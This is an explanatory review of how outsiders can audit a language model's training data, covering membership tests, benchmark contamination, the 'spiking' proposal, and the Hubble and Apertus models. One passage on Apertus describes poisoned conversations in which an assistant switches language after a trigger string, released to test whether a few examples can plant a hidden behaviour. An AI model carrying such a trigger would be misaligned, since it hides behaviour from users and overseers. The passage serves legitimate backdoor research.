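# Releasing Training Data to External Auditors: Costs, Cooperation and Precedents

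## What auditors of AI models can see, and why random insertion helps

A large language model learns to write by repeatedly predicting the next word in a very large collection of documents, called its training corpus. For most widely used models, only the developer, the organisation that trains the model and holds the data, can read the corpus. Authors may want to know whether it includes their work, researchers whether it includes questions from the AI tests they publish, and regulators whether it includes personal data. An auditor is anyone outside the developer who checks a model or the claims about it. Developers rarely give auditors the whole corpus, but they can release a more limited record. A developer can take a set of similar texts, add a random selection of them to the corpus, and later publish a list of which were added and which were kept out.

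Suppose a novelist types half a paragraph of her book into a chatbot and gets back something very close to the other half. The model may have memorised the book, or it may just be good at predicting her style and genre, in which case it should do about as well on a chapter she has never published. It may also have been trained on a review that quoted the paragraph. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) measured, for 14 models and 200 books, how likely each model was to continue a passage word for word. Llama 3 and 3.1 70B, two large models from Meta, appear to have memorised most of several books and all of a few. Other models reproduced little of a book except certain passages, which they may have learned from copies elsewhere.

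Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The word "book" is typically one token, while a rare surname is several. Memorisation is a model's retention of particular training texts, as when it reproduces a page of a novel. Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in the training corpus. For example, an auditor might notice that a model predicts every word of an obscure recipe blog unusually well and conclude that it trained on the blog. Contamination is the presence of test questions in the corpus. A model trained on a maths exam and its answers will score better on that exam than its ability warrants.

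Most membership tests start by feeding a text to the model and recording the probability it assigns to each token. High probabilities alone are weak evidence that the text was in the training data, because some texts, such as nursery rhymes and standard legal notices, are easy to predict for other reasons. The auditor also needs to know how the model would have scored the same text had it not been trained on it.

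### Old texts against new ones

Nobody outside the developer can rerun the training without the novel, so researchers compared two sets of texts instead. The first set dated from before the developer collected the corpus, and they assumed that the model had trained on it. The second dated from after the collection, so the model could not have trained on it. They usually scored a test by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that it ranks a random text from the corpus above a random text from outside it. A perfect test scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Several tests scored about 0.8 on these comparisons.

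The two sets of texts differ in much more than whether the model was trained on them. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) examined BookMIA, a set of excerpts from older books that GPT-3 had memorised and from books first published in 2023 or later. The best published test, which queried GPT-3, scored 0.88. A simple classifier that counted the words in each excerpt, without querying any model, scored 0.914. Recurring authors and character names accounted for some of that score, but the classifier still scored 0.80 when no author appeared in both its training and test data. Blind methods like this one beat the published tests on all eight datasets studied. Even texts written a month apart differed detectably. Scientific papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain the term "GPT-4"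 or a tag for one conference's final drafts.

Two papers from 2024 compared texts that a model had seen in training with unseen texts of the same age and from the same sources. They used Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public collection called the Pile, part of which its makers had set aside before training. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five tests and found scores below 0.6 nearly everywhere, though computer code was an exception. On Wikipedia articles, the best test scored 0.58 against the largest model. When the researchers replaced the set-aside articles with ones written from August 2023 onwards, the same test on the same model scored 0.80.

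In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) saw a similar drop, from about 0.7 to about 0.5, for a test that uses only the least expected words in a passage. They also ran a check that seems decisive to me.

Researchers gave the test two sets of Wikipedia text, one older and one newer, neither of which the model had trained on. The test still separated them with a score of 0.7, because it was detecting the difference in dates.

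Scores on matched texts are low because training passes over an enormous corpus roughly once, so a single document has little effect on the model. The texts left out of training also overlap with those included. Duan and colleagues found that over 30% of the seven-word sequences in the set-aside Wikipedia articles occurred somewhere in the Pile.

Better methods have helped only somewhat. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models on different random subsets of a corpus to learn how a model's confidence in a text changes when that text is in its training data. This is about the strongest approach known, and a novelist could not come close to affording it. It scored above chance (0.5) but stayed under 0.7 in ordinary training conditions. Shi, Xiang and colleagues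 (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, tried 18 tests on texts that they had matched for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality. The best test averaged 0.68. When they deliberately mismatched the texts, scores moved by as much as 0.42, more than twice the best test's margin over chance.

### Why careful matching still falls short of proof

In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that no membership test on ordinary text, however good, can supply convincing evidence against a commercial model. To persuade a judge, an accuser must be able to state the test's false-positive rate, which is how often it would flag an innocent developer.

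To define the false-positive rate, the paper imagines a developer who has collected the novel and then flips a coin to decide whether to remove it before training. The rate is the probability that the test wrongly indicates the model was trained on the novel if the novel was removed. Estimating it directly requires training models without the novel, and an outsider lacks the corpus, the training recipe and the money to do that. Running the test on other books the model wasn't trained on measures a different probability. Suppose that, through accidents of training, a model has an even chance of predicting this novel's text well without having trained on it, but predicts every other unseen book poorly. The other books would suggest a false-positive rate of zero, when the true rate is one half.

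Maini and colleagues proposed a way round this, in which an author compares published work with her own unpublished drafts and combines the evidence from many passages. Zhang and colleagues reply that drafts are less polished than finished text, and that publication itself changes the corpus. Suppose J.K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random, and "Leo Osborne" had been as likely as "Harry Potter". A model that was never trained on the novels would still assign the published version a higher probability, because encyclopedia entries, reviews and fan pages use the name so often. This second objection is strongest for famous books. Other texts repeat less of an obscure manuscript, but its author would struggle to show how little.

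The paper's argument still allows the novelist one kind of evidence that a model trained on the novel. If the model reproduces a long and distinctive passage from a short prompt, that is unlikely to be a coincidence. Failure to reproduce the passage is only weak evidence against training, since a model can train on a text without being able to reproduce it.

### What a coin flip changes

With random insertion, the developer prepares pairs of similar texts and flips a coin for each pair to decide which text to train on and which to keep back. The text used in training is the inserted text (papers also call it a canary or a spike), and the other is the held-out text. The assignment record lists which was which and how many copies of each inserted text went in. Because the choice is random, age, style and difficulty can line up with training only by chance, and the odds of that can be calculated.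 With 20 pairs, a model on which training left no trace should favour the inserted text about ten times, and would do so 15 times or more in only about 2% of cases. The auditor can work this out without seeing the rest of the corpus or training anything.

Zhang and colleagues give a general version. Someone draws one text at random from a set of *N* candidates, and the auditor later ranks all *N* by the model's confidence. If the model never trained on the drawn text, the chance that it ranks in the top *k* is at most *k*/*N*, because only *k* candidates can occupy those places and the draw was independent of the model. With 1,000 candidates and a cut-off at the top ten, the false-positive rate is at most 1%. The bound fails if other texts in the corpus quote or resemble the drawn text, so the paper favours random-looking strings that nobody would quote. *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks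 on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, likewise recommends random splits and random insertions rather than texts that researchers gather afterwards.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, applied random insertion to OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of its training, inserting one document from each of 7,814 pairs, chosen by coin flip. The inserted documents made up 0.135% of the tokens. They compared the result with the institute's own run, which used the same data in the same order without the insertions.

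The held-out texts help auditors separate memorisation from general improvement. In one case, scientific papers that nobody had inserted also became easier for the new model to predict, apparently because it had read others like them. This spillover was nearly twice as large as the extra gain from insertion. An auditor with only the inserted papers would have counted both as memorisation.

Single documents remained hard to identify. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the main test caught 3.8% of the documents inserted once. Separate cut-offs for each kind of text and a refined score raised that to 31.4%. Collections were easier to detect, and 13 pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the set, at the usual 5% significance level. For papers inserted up to 32 times, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, and the test began to catch most of them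 somewhere between four and eight copies. These figures come from one small model and rely on a comparison run that no real outsider would have. With only the published earlier version of the model for comparison, the auditor would need 87 pairs.

Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, propose a partial substitute for random insertion for models that are already trained. Web text and code contain random strings, such as file fingerprints and shortened links. An auditor can generate new strings by the same rule and use them as held-out text. The developer doesn't have to help during training, but the method works only for data that contains such strings.

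### What a developer could release

Random insertion is one option among several. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts disclosures into levels, from documentation (1a and 1b) to access to the data (2a to 2c). It has no separate level for the assignment record, so the table places the record by how much an auditor can learn from it.

| What the developer releases | Level | What an auditor can do | What the auditor still lacks |
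|---|---|---|---|
| A description of sources, processing, licences and labour | 1a, 1b | Learn in general terms whether the corpus holds personal or copyrighted material | A way to confirm the description |
| Yes-or-no answers about single documents | 2a | Ask about one book or one test question | A way to confirm the answers |
| Samples or parts of the corpus | 2b | Inspect real data and, with a large random sample, judge how representative it is | Knowledge of the remainder |
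| Inserted and held-out texts with the assignment record | None | Measure memorisation and the error rates of membership tests | Answers about any other text |
| The full corpus | 2c | Search for anything | A random comparison group |

The record overlaps with two of the levels, since it gives yes-or-no answers for a list that the developer chose and exposes a small part of the corpus. It also identifies texts that were left out at random, which even the full corpus does not. *OLMo-Detect*, for example, had access to all of OLMo 2's data and still needed elaborate matching to construct a fair set of unseen texts. The ordering looks different for secrecy, because a sample of real data may reveal more about a developer's methods than thousands of texts that the developer picked for publication.

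The record is also reliable only if the developer is honest. A developer could list texts as inserted that it never trained on, which would make its model seem to memorise less than it does. Yes-or-no answers also depend on the developer's honesty because, as Shen and colleagues note, checking them requires the actual training data.

What kind of release is enough depends on who needs access. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists third-party auditors, government AI safety institutes and academic researchers as outsiders likely to need access. Authors and data-protection regulators are also likely to need it.

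- The novelist needs a yes-or-no answer about her book. Shen and colleagues found no current policy that obliges developers to give one; disclosure laws such as California's stop at descriptions.
- An evaluator, whether a hired firm or a government institute, needs to know whether test questions were in the corpus, or failing that, how much a leaked question lifts a score. Inserted test questions can measure the lift, which is the idea behind a 2026 proposal known as spiking.
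- A privacy researcher may want to check a claim of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what a computation reveals. Inserted and held-out records suit this well.
- A regulator who doubts a developer's description of its data may need the corpus itself.
- Academics who study how data shapes a model's behaviour need to see the data, while those who study memorisation can do much of their work with the assignment record.

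Reuel and colleagues also list reasons developers might refuse wider access. Datasets are expensive to assemble, sharing them can give away intellectual property, and in some cases it would reveal that a developer knowingly trained on illegally collected material. An assignment record raises none of these concerns directly, provided the developer has the right to publish the texts it inserts.

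## Test questions inserted on purpose: the 2026 spiking proposal

An assignment record can be used to correct test scores. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Once a benchmark is on the web, copies of its questions tend to end up in training data. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers deliberately add a few benchmark questions to the training data at known rates, which it calls spiking. By comparing the model's results on these questions with its results on held-out ones, a developer can measure the effect of memorisation in that particular model and estimate what it would have scored if no questions had leaked.

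Outsiders have tried to measure the same inflation without the developer's help, often by rewording the questions. If a model does much better on the published wording than on a fresh one, it has probably memorised the published wording. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, built an audit of this kind and measured how much it misses. They fine-tuned four models (gave each a short round of extra training) on a hundred questions from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Compared with questions they had not leaked, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on rewordings the models had never seen, since a reworded problem keeps its numbers and its answer. An auditor who compares the two wordings would detect only the 6-point difference. Such an audit misses an estimated 76% of the effect, with a wide interval of 50% to 113%.

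Random insertion avoids this problem because the auditor compares questions that were in the corpus with questions that weren't, so no question needs a second wording.

### The Hubble models

To check whether a correction works, researchers need to know what the model would have scored without contamination, which is unknown for almost all models. In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) had already trained pairs of open models that provide this score. The standard model in each pair trained on an ordinary English web corpus, and the perturbed model trained on the same corpus in nearly the same order, with extra texts inserted between documents. The eight core models have 1 billion or 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

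The inserted texts include passages from famous and obscure books, recent Wikipedia articles, invented biographies, court records, chat logs and questions from several benchmarks. The researchers randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Roughly half were assigned zero copies and became the held-out texts. Including repeats, the insertions totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger. The perturbed models did about as well as their twins on general tests.

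The copy counts would be wrong if the corpus already contained the same texts, so the researchers removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with the longer insertions. They also dropped any short test question that already appeared word for word in the corpus. There was still a problem with ELLie, a benchmark that tests whether a model understands sentences with words left out. Many of its questions share an opening sentence, and random assignment put some questions with a given opening into the corpus and held back others. The perturbed models then answered more than half of the held-out questions correctly, while the standard models got almost none. A developer who spikes a benchmark has to insert all of the questions in a very similar set or hold them all out, so that the held-out questions remain a clean comparison.

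The main finding is that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus. Both 8-billion-parameter perturbed models were trained on the same insertions, but the one with the larger corpus memorised less at the same number of copies on nearly every task. A password that appears once is therefore at more risk in a small corpus than in a large one. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, found something similar for MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. Further training on fresh data reduced the effect of contamination.

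The timing of the insertions also affects how much a model memorises. In six smaller Hubble models, the researchers confined the insertions to one part of training. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not retained them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than if they had been spread evenly. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025), which describes many insertion experiments within a single training run, also reports that the effect of contamination grows with the number of copies and that a model can later forget the inserted text.

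Membership tests need fewer copies of a passage to detect it in a larger model. For passages from obscure books inserted 16 times into the 500-billion-token corpus, one test scored 0.81 on the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.61 on the 1-billion-parameter model. With a single copy, it scored below 0.55 on both.

No general rule predicts memorisation from the number of copies, because the relationship depends on the model, the corpus and when the copies appeared in training. A developer who wants to know how memorisation shows up in a new model has to insert texts into that model's own corpus.

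### From inserted questions to a probability

The correction starts with a membership test, which gives each question a score. The simplest score is the average log-probability that the model assigns to the question's tokens. Min-K% averages only the least probable tokens, and Min-K%++ also adjusts each token's log-probability for how spread out the model's predictions were at that position. None of these scores is strong evidence by itself that the model was trained on a question, since easily predicted questions score high too.

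The assignment record makes the score usable, because the developer can look up how often a question with a given score turned out to be an inserted one. Suppose ten of the developer's questions score close to some value, and nine of them were insertions. Another test question with that score, whose history nobody knows, then gets a contamination probability of about 0.9. In practice the researchers fit a smooth curve to all the questions at once, a method known as Platt scaling:

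P(contaminated) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*as* + *b*))

Here *s* is the score, *a* sets how steeply the probability rises with it, and *b* shifts the curve left or right. The fitted curve is the memorisation predictor. Random assignment keeps the curve from partly measuring how easy the questions are.

The predictor can work better when more copies of a question have leaked. Wei, Li and colleagues tested it on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects. Min-K%++ had an AUC of 0.56 for questions inserted once, 0.79 for 16 copies and 1.00 for 64 or 256 copies. Single copies are almost undetectable, as Duan and colleagues had found with other models.

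Some corrections also need a correctness predictor, which estimates the chance that the model would have answered a question correctly without having seen it. The researchers mostly based this estimate on a second language model, Alibaba's open model Qwen3 8B. They recorded how confident Qwen3 8B was in the right answer to each question, then fitted another curve relating that confidence to the Hubble model's success on clean questions. If Qwen3 8B had memorised the benchmark, its confidence would be a poorer guide to difficulty.

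### Four estimates of the clean score

For each question on a test of *n* questions, *y* is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it did not. The predicted probability of contamination is *m*, and the predicted chance of a correct answer without contamination is *c*. The paper compares four estimates of the clean score.

Suppose a model answers eight of a test's ten questions correctly. Four questions, all answered correctly, each have a contamination probability of 0.9. The other six, of which the model got four right, each have a probability of 0.1. The correctness predictor gives 0.6 for every question.

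| Estimate | Formula | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Σ*y* / *n* | 0.80 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | Σ(1 − *m*)*y* / Σ(1 − *m*) | 0.69 |
| Imputation | Σ*c* / *n* | 0.60 |
| Combined | Σ[*mc* + (1 − *m*)*y*] / *n* | 0.65 |

The naive estimate is the ordinary test score. Inverse propensity weighting, a technique from causal inference, counts each question in proportion to how likely it is to be clean. The four suspicious questions get a weight of 0.1 each and the other six get 0.9 each, so the weights total 5.8. The correct answers contribute 0.4 from the suspicious group and 3.6 from the rest, so the weighted score is 4.0 divided by 5.8, or about 0.69.

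Imputation ignores the model's answers and averages the predictions, which here gives 0.60.

The combined estimate weights the observed answer by how clean the question looks and gives the remaining weight to the prediction. Each suspicious question counts for 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.64. Among the other questions, each correct answer counts for 0.96 and each wrong one for 0.06. The total is 6.52 out of ten, or about 0.65.

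The estimates differ more if the suspicious questions are hard. If the correctness predictor gives 0.2 for those four and still gives 0.6 for the others, the combined estimate falls to about 0.51. Inverse propensity weighting stays at 0.69 because it gives the four questions almost no weight and treats the remaining six as representative of the whole test. The combined estimate still counts the hard questions, using the correctness predictor to estimate how the model would have done on them, so its accuracy depends on how well the predictor captures their difficulty.

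### How close the corrections came

Wei, Li and colleagues tried the estimates on the pair of Hubble models with 8 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens. They used half of the inserted and held-out questions, about 4,000 per benchmark, to fit the predictors. They assembled simulated tests of 500 questions from the other half, with 30% of the questions in each test contaminated. They treated the standard model's score on the same 500 questions as the right answer. They repeated this 1,000 times for each setting and reported the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points. The combined column below uses Min-K%++ and Qwen3 8B.

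| Contaminated MMLU questions | No correction | Inverse propensity | Imputation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Easy, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 15.5 | 11.2 |
| Medium, 64 or 256 copies | 10.3 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| Hard, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 10.5 | 15.4 |

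The correction works well when contamination is heavy and random. The ordinary score is off by 13.1 points, weighting reduces the error to 6.4, and the combined estimate reduces it to 1.8. When contamination is light, with a single copy of each leaked question, the score changes by less than two points, and most corrections add about as much error as they remove, or more.

The last row is the worrying one, as rough arithmetic shows. The standard model answers about 54% of MMLU questions correctly. If 30% of a test consists of hard questions that it would nearly always get wrong, its true score is about 38%. A model that has memorised those questions gets them all right and scores about 68%, which is 30 points too high. Even if a perfect detector removed every leaked question, the score would be about 54%, still 16 points too high, because the hard questions would be gone. Imputation and the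 combined estimate are closer, but still 10 to 15 points off.

When the leaked questions are easy, correction makes the score less accurate. The model would have answered them correctly anyway, so the leak barely raised its score, and the ordinary score is accurate to within half a point. The combined estimate replaces those correct answers with more cautious predictions and is off by 11.2 points. An auditor of a real model doesn't know whether easy or hard questions leaked. The correctness predictor is supposed to tell them apart, but these two rows suggest that it can't yet do so well enough.

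Results on the other benchmarks were mostly similar. Under heavy random contamination, the combined estimate cut the error to below 2 points on HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and the fill-in version of WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). It did worse on PopQA, which asks for short factual answers. The ordinary score there was 24 points too high, and the combined estimate was still off by 9.1 points, while imputation alone got within 1.4.

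The PopQA result is odd because the membership test separated heavily copied PopQA questions from clean ones almost perfectly. The problem must have been that the probabilities were too far from 0 and 1, probably because the researchers fitted one curve to all the inserted questions together. Questions inserted once score much like held-out ones, which flattens the curve and keeps the probability for heavily copied questions from getting close to 1.

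The researchers also tested a method that Singh and colleagues proposed in 2024, which needs no inserted questions. It drops the questions with the most suspicious scores, using a rule of thumb to set the cut-off based on how much contamination seems to have raised the result. In most of the simulations, this rule marked about 60% of the questions as contaminated, twice the true share. On PIQA and HellaSwag, the method did worse than no correction whenever the contamination was random. On MMLU, it did better than the spiking-based weighting under heavy random contamination, with an error of 2.1 points against 6.4. However, the paper lists the same six error values for this method on WinoGrande and MMLU, so one of the two rows may have been copied by mistake.

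### How many insertions, and of which texts

A test question that the developer inserts for calibration can no longer be used to test that model. Under heavy random contamination, inverse propensity weighting needed only about ten such examples, spread across different numbers of copies, because its curve has just two numbers to fit and heavily copied questions stand out clearly. Imputation, which relies on the correctness predictor, needed several hundred examples to match or beat the weighting, so a developer who inserts only ten questions gets the weaker correction.

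Inserting ordinary text instead of test questions would be more convenient still, because a developer can't spike every benchmark in advance and may struggle to find questions from a popular one that aren't already in its corpus. The researchers therefore fitted the curve on inserted and held-out Wikipedia passages and applied it to test questions. The table shows the typical error in points without correction and then with inverse propensity weighting, using Min-K% calibrated on Wikipedia.

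| Benchmark | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 1.1 → 1.7 | 3.0 → 1.3 | 4.6 → 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 0.9 → 5.7 | 5.1 → 3.5 | 5.8 → 5.4 |
| MMLU | 1.8 → 3.6 | 6.4 → 6.9 | 13.1 → 5.5 |
| PIQA | 0.9 → 4.4 | 3.0 → 3.5 | 5.3 → 3.9 |
| PopQA | 2.4 → 5.5 | 11.6 → 3.9 | 24.0 → 5.8 |

The transfer helps when contamination is heavy. The researchers write that predictors calibrated on Wikipedia closely match those calibrated on the benchmark itself. That is fair for MMLU, where the errors are 5.5 and 4.7 points, but less so for HellaSwag (5.4 against 2.4) and PIQA (3.9 against 1.3). At one copy, the Wikipedia calibration made every score worse, so an auditor who doesn't know how heavily a benchmark leaked could easily make its scores worse by using it.

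Calibration carried over better from one benchmark to another. With Min-K%, a curve fitted on any of the five benchmarks improved the score on every other under heavy contamination. Sometimes a curve fitted on another benchmark did better than one fitted on the benchmark being tested. For PopQA, calibration on HellaSwag left an error of 1.1 points, while calibration on PopQA's own questions left 8.6, another sign that the fitted probabilities need improvement.

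The choice of detector also matters. Min-K%++ was the best detector on MMLU, but when the researchers calibrated it on Wikipedia, the corrected scores had exactly the same errors as the uncorrected scores on every benchmark and at every number of copies. This would happen if the curve gave every question in a benchmark the same probability. The researchers attribute the weaker transfer to how Min-K%++ normalises its scores, which varies between datasets.

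A developer planning to spike with ordinary text would therefore do better with the simpler test. It would also want to consider that a detector that transfers from Wikipedia to exam questions might also transfer to copyrighted books.

### What the simulation leaves out

All the leaked questions in the simulation were exact copies. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) distinguishes these from semantic duplicates, which express the same meaning as a test question in different words. Real corpora contain both. If a question appeared in the training data only as a paraphrase, a score based on its exact wording may be low, and the correction would then not remove any resulting inflation.

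The evidence conflicts on how much this matters. Opoku and Banahene found that most of the benefit of a leak survives rewording. Wei, Godbole and colleagues did the reverse, training two Hubble models on paraphrases of MMLU questions and testing them on the originals. Both scored no better than guessing. But those models trained on only 100 billion tokens, and at that stage even the standard 8-billion-parameter model scored just 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. They may have been too weak to benefit from a paraphrase. Opoku and Banahene leaked their questions into models that had already finished their main training. That seems closer to the situation of a capable commercial model, although the leak was more concentrated than a stray web page would be.

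Training data can also raise a score without containing any version of the test. In *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, Larsen, Teh and colleagues study "benchmaxxing", in which developers train on artificial data that closely resembles a benchmark. Because no individual question has leaked, a memorisation predictor cannot detect this practice.

Every simulated test had the same share of contaminated questions, 30%. That is not too far from the share in Hubble, where about half of the test questions went into the corpus. The fitted curve therefore gives a question with an uninformative score a probability of contamination of around one half. If only 2% of a real benchmark had leaked, the same curve would give many clean questions too high a probability, and the combined estimate would replace many genuine answers with predictions.

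The simulation also leaves out spillover from leaked questions to clean ones, because it uses the standard model's answers to the clean questions, and no insertion could have affected those. The researchers regard spillover as a form of learning that needs no correction. Spillover was small in Hubble, where perturbed models did no better than standard ones on most held-out test questions. They made small gains on PopQA and in some settings on HellaSwag, and did slightly worse on WinoGrande.

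The test was also small in scale. The model has 8 billion parameters, and its corpus of 500 billion tokens is a thirtieth of the 15 trillion that Meta used for Llama 3. A larger corpus dilutes each copy, but a larger model memorises more readily, and the Hubble results can't show how these effects balance in a model many times the size. A developer could find out by inserting texts at several different rates, as the proposal already recommends. However, it would have no otherwise identical, uncontaminated model against which to check the corrected score. The Hubble project used about 200,000 hours of processor time on its models, and no company is likely to train its largest model twice to get a more accurate test score.

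### What the proposal asks of developers

An outsider can do a limited version of spiking without a developer's help. Wei's doctoral thesis, *Statistically principled measurement of large language models by spiking the training data* (2026), which brings the two projects together, describes a test in which an author adds a random string of characters to all her web pages and later compares it with random strings she didn't use. But she can't control whether a developer collects her pages or how many copies remain after filtering. Inserting test questions at known rates requires the developer's cooperation, as Wei, Li and colleagues acknowledge.

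They argue that releasing the spiked data would be a compromise. They consider black-box access, which only lets an auditor send prompts and read the replies, too little for a rigorous audit. Full access to a model's internals is, according to Wei, "not commercially feasible". He sees spiking as a middle way because many useful measurements need only the model and the list of inserted examples. He compares it to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires large social media companies to give approved researchers access to data, and he hopes that standards bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology will eventually write rules for spiking.

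Auditors would need more than the list, however. All the memorisation scores in the paper use the probability that the model assigned to each token of the question, and Min-K%++ also uses the model's predictions for the other possible tokens. Many commercial services return only the generated text. For the compromise to work, a developer would have to release the assignment record and give auditors access to these probabilities, or compute the scores itself and ask auditors to trust them.

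Wei writes that he usually hears two objections. The first is that insertions might make the model worse. He answers that the insertions in Hubble's training data were a tiny fraction of it and did no measurable damage. The second is that developers have no reason to bother. He replies that accurate scores can be commercially useful and that measurements of memorisation might help a developer defend itself in court.

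The commercial argument looks weak for test scores. A correction usually lowers the score, so a developer that publishes corrected results when its competitors don't will look worse than it is. Developers may also feel only modest pressure to correct their scores if contamination affects most models alike. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared model rankings on original and paraphrased questions and found few changes. Opoku and Banahene showed that paraphrases hide much of the effect, so the true rankings could differ more. Even so, the buyers who care most about a corrected score are probably those who need to know whether a model is good enough for a job, rather than which model ranks first.

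Wei, Li and colleagues take some encouragement from Apertus, an open Swiss model whose developers inserted texts of their own to study memorisation.

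## Apertus: a large model released with its inserted passages

In September 2025, the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a pair of open language models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The developers trained both models on 15 trillion tokens, thirty times as many as the largest Hubble corpus. They inserted passages from old books into the training data, some up to 128 times, and published the passages so others could repeat their memorisation test. The models reproduced almost none of the inserted text.

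### What the developers inserted

The passages come from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of books. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) explain in *Apertus*, the project's technical report, that these books resemble copyrighted ones but carry permissive terms, so a developer can publish them. The developers sorted the passages into groups and repeated each group in the corpus a different number of times, from 1 to 128. They left out one more group to serve as held-out texts.

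The inserted passages came in two sets. The first had 500 passages per group, totaling 1.78 billion tokens, and the second had 167 new passages per group, totaling 583 million. Together they made up about 0.016% of the corpus. The 70-billion-parameter model's training data included the first set in the first 9 trillion tokens and the second in the next 3 trillion. The last 3 trillion tokens contained neither. The smaller model's training data switched from the first set to the second after about 7 trillion tokens.

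The copy counts are planned numbers and may differ from the actual ones, because neither model was trained on all the text the developers had prepared for each stage. If the software drew evenly from everything listed for a stage, the larger model was trained on about as many copies of the first set as planned, but only about 36% of the planned copies of the second. A passage in the second set meant to appear 128 times would then have appeared about 46 times.

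The technical report calls the copy counts precisely controlled but doesn't describe assigning passages to groups at random. The groups do look alike on the one measure it gives, the share of distinct tokens in each passage's ending, which varies between 0.535 and 0.540.

The developers also published a set of artificial texts. Some contain false facts about Pokémon, with 50 documents for each. Others are conversations in which an assistant switches to German after a particular string of characters, included to test whether a few poisoned examples can plant a hidden behaviour. The developers chose harmless behaviours that later training could easily overwrite. The set also includes random strings, invented personal details and documents about 100 fictional events. The developers held out some of the event documents and repeated the rest 10, 100 or 1,000 times. An auditor can use the event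 documents to test whether a model learned what happened without learning the exact wording, which isn't possible with the book passages. The published memorisation scores cover only the book passages.

The Gutenberg passages may take some effort to find. In April 2026, the dataset page of the Swiss AI Initiative, the project behind Apertus, listed the artificial texts but nothing under the name the technical report gives for the Gutenberg passages. It did list a preprocessed Gutenberg collection, which may or may not be the same material.

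### How much the models reproduced

To test a passage, the developers gave the model between 50 and 5,000 tokens of it, let the model write the next 500, and compared the result with the book. They scored the match with Rouge-L, which finds the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, and divides its length by the length of the original. For example, if each word is a token and the book has "the old man walked slowly home" where the model writes "the man went slowly home", the two share "the man slowly home", which is four of the original six tokens, so the score is 0.67.

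Even unrelated texts score above zero, because common words like "the" and "and" turn up in the same order by chance. The held-out passages scored about 0.18. The table gives results for the larger model, which was given 500 tokens of each passage. In the "top choice" columns, the model always wrote its most probable next token, and in the "sampled" column, it drew at random from the probable ones.

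| Planned copies | Rouge-L, top choice | Rouge-L, sampled | Share of distinct tokens, top choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (held out) | 0.178 | 0.175 | 0.229 |
| 1 | 0.184 | 0.178 | 0.220 |
| 16 | 0.184 | 0.177 | 0.235 |
| 64 | 0.184 | 0.179 | 0.270 |
| 128 | 0.188 | 0.180 | 0.313 |

Rouge-L hardly changes with the number of copies. Neither does the longest unbroken match, which is about 5 tokens out of 500 for held-out passages and 6 for those repeated 128 times. The developers included the sampled runs because the model tends to repeat itself when it always picks the most likely next token, and a repetitive text would score low even if the model had memorised the passage. Sampling removed the repetition but did not change the scores.

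The last column suggests that the repeated passages did affect the model. When the model continued a passage it had seen many times, it repeated itself less, using about 40 more distinct tokens in every 500 than for a held-out passage. Rouge-L measures only reproduction, so a membership test based on token probabilities might still pick out the passages the model trained on. Anyone can run such a test, because the models and the passages are public.

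### The Goldfish loss

Hernández-Cano and colleagues credit the result to the Goldfish loss, a change to the training procedure that Hans and colleagues proposed in 2024. A loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts its training text, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Ordinary training counts every token. The Goldfish loss skips some:

loss = −(1/|*G*|) Σ *G*ᵢ log P(*x*ᵢ | all earlier tokens)

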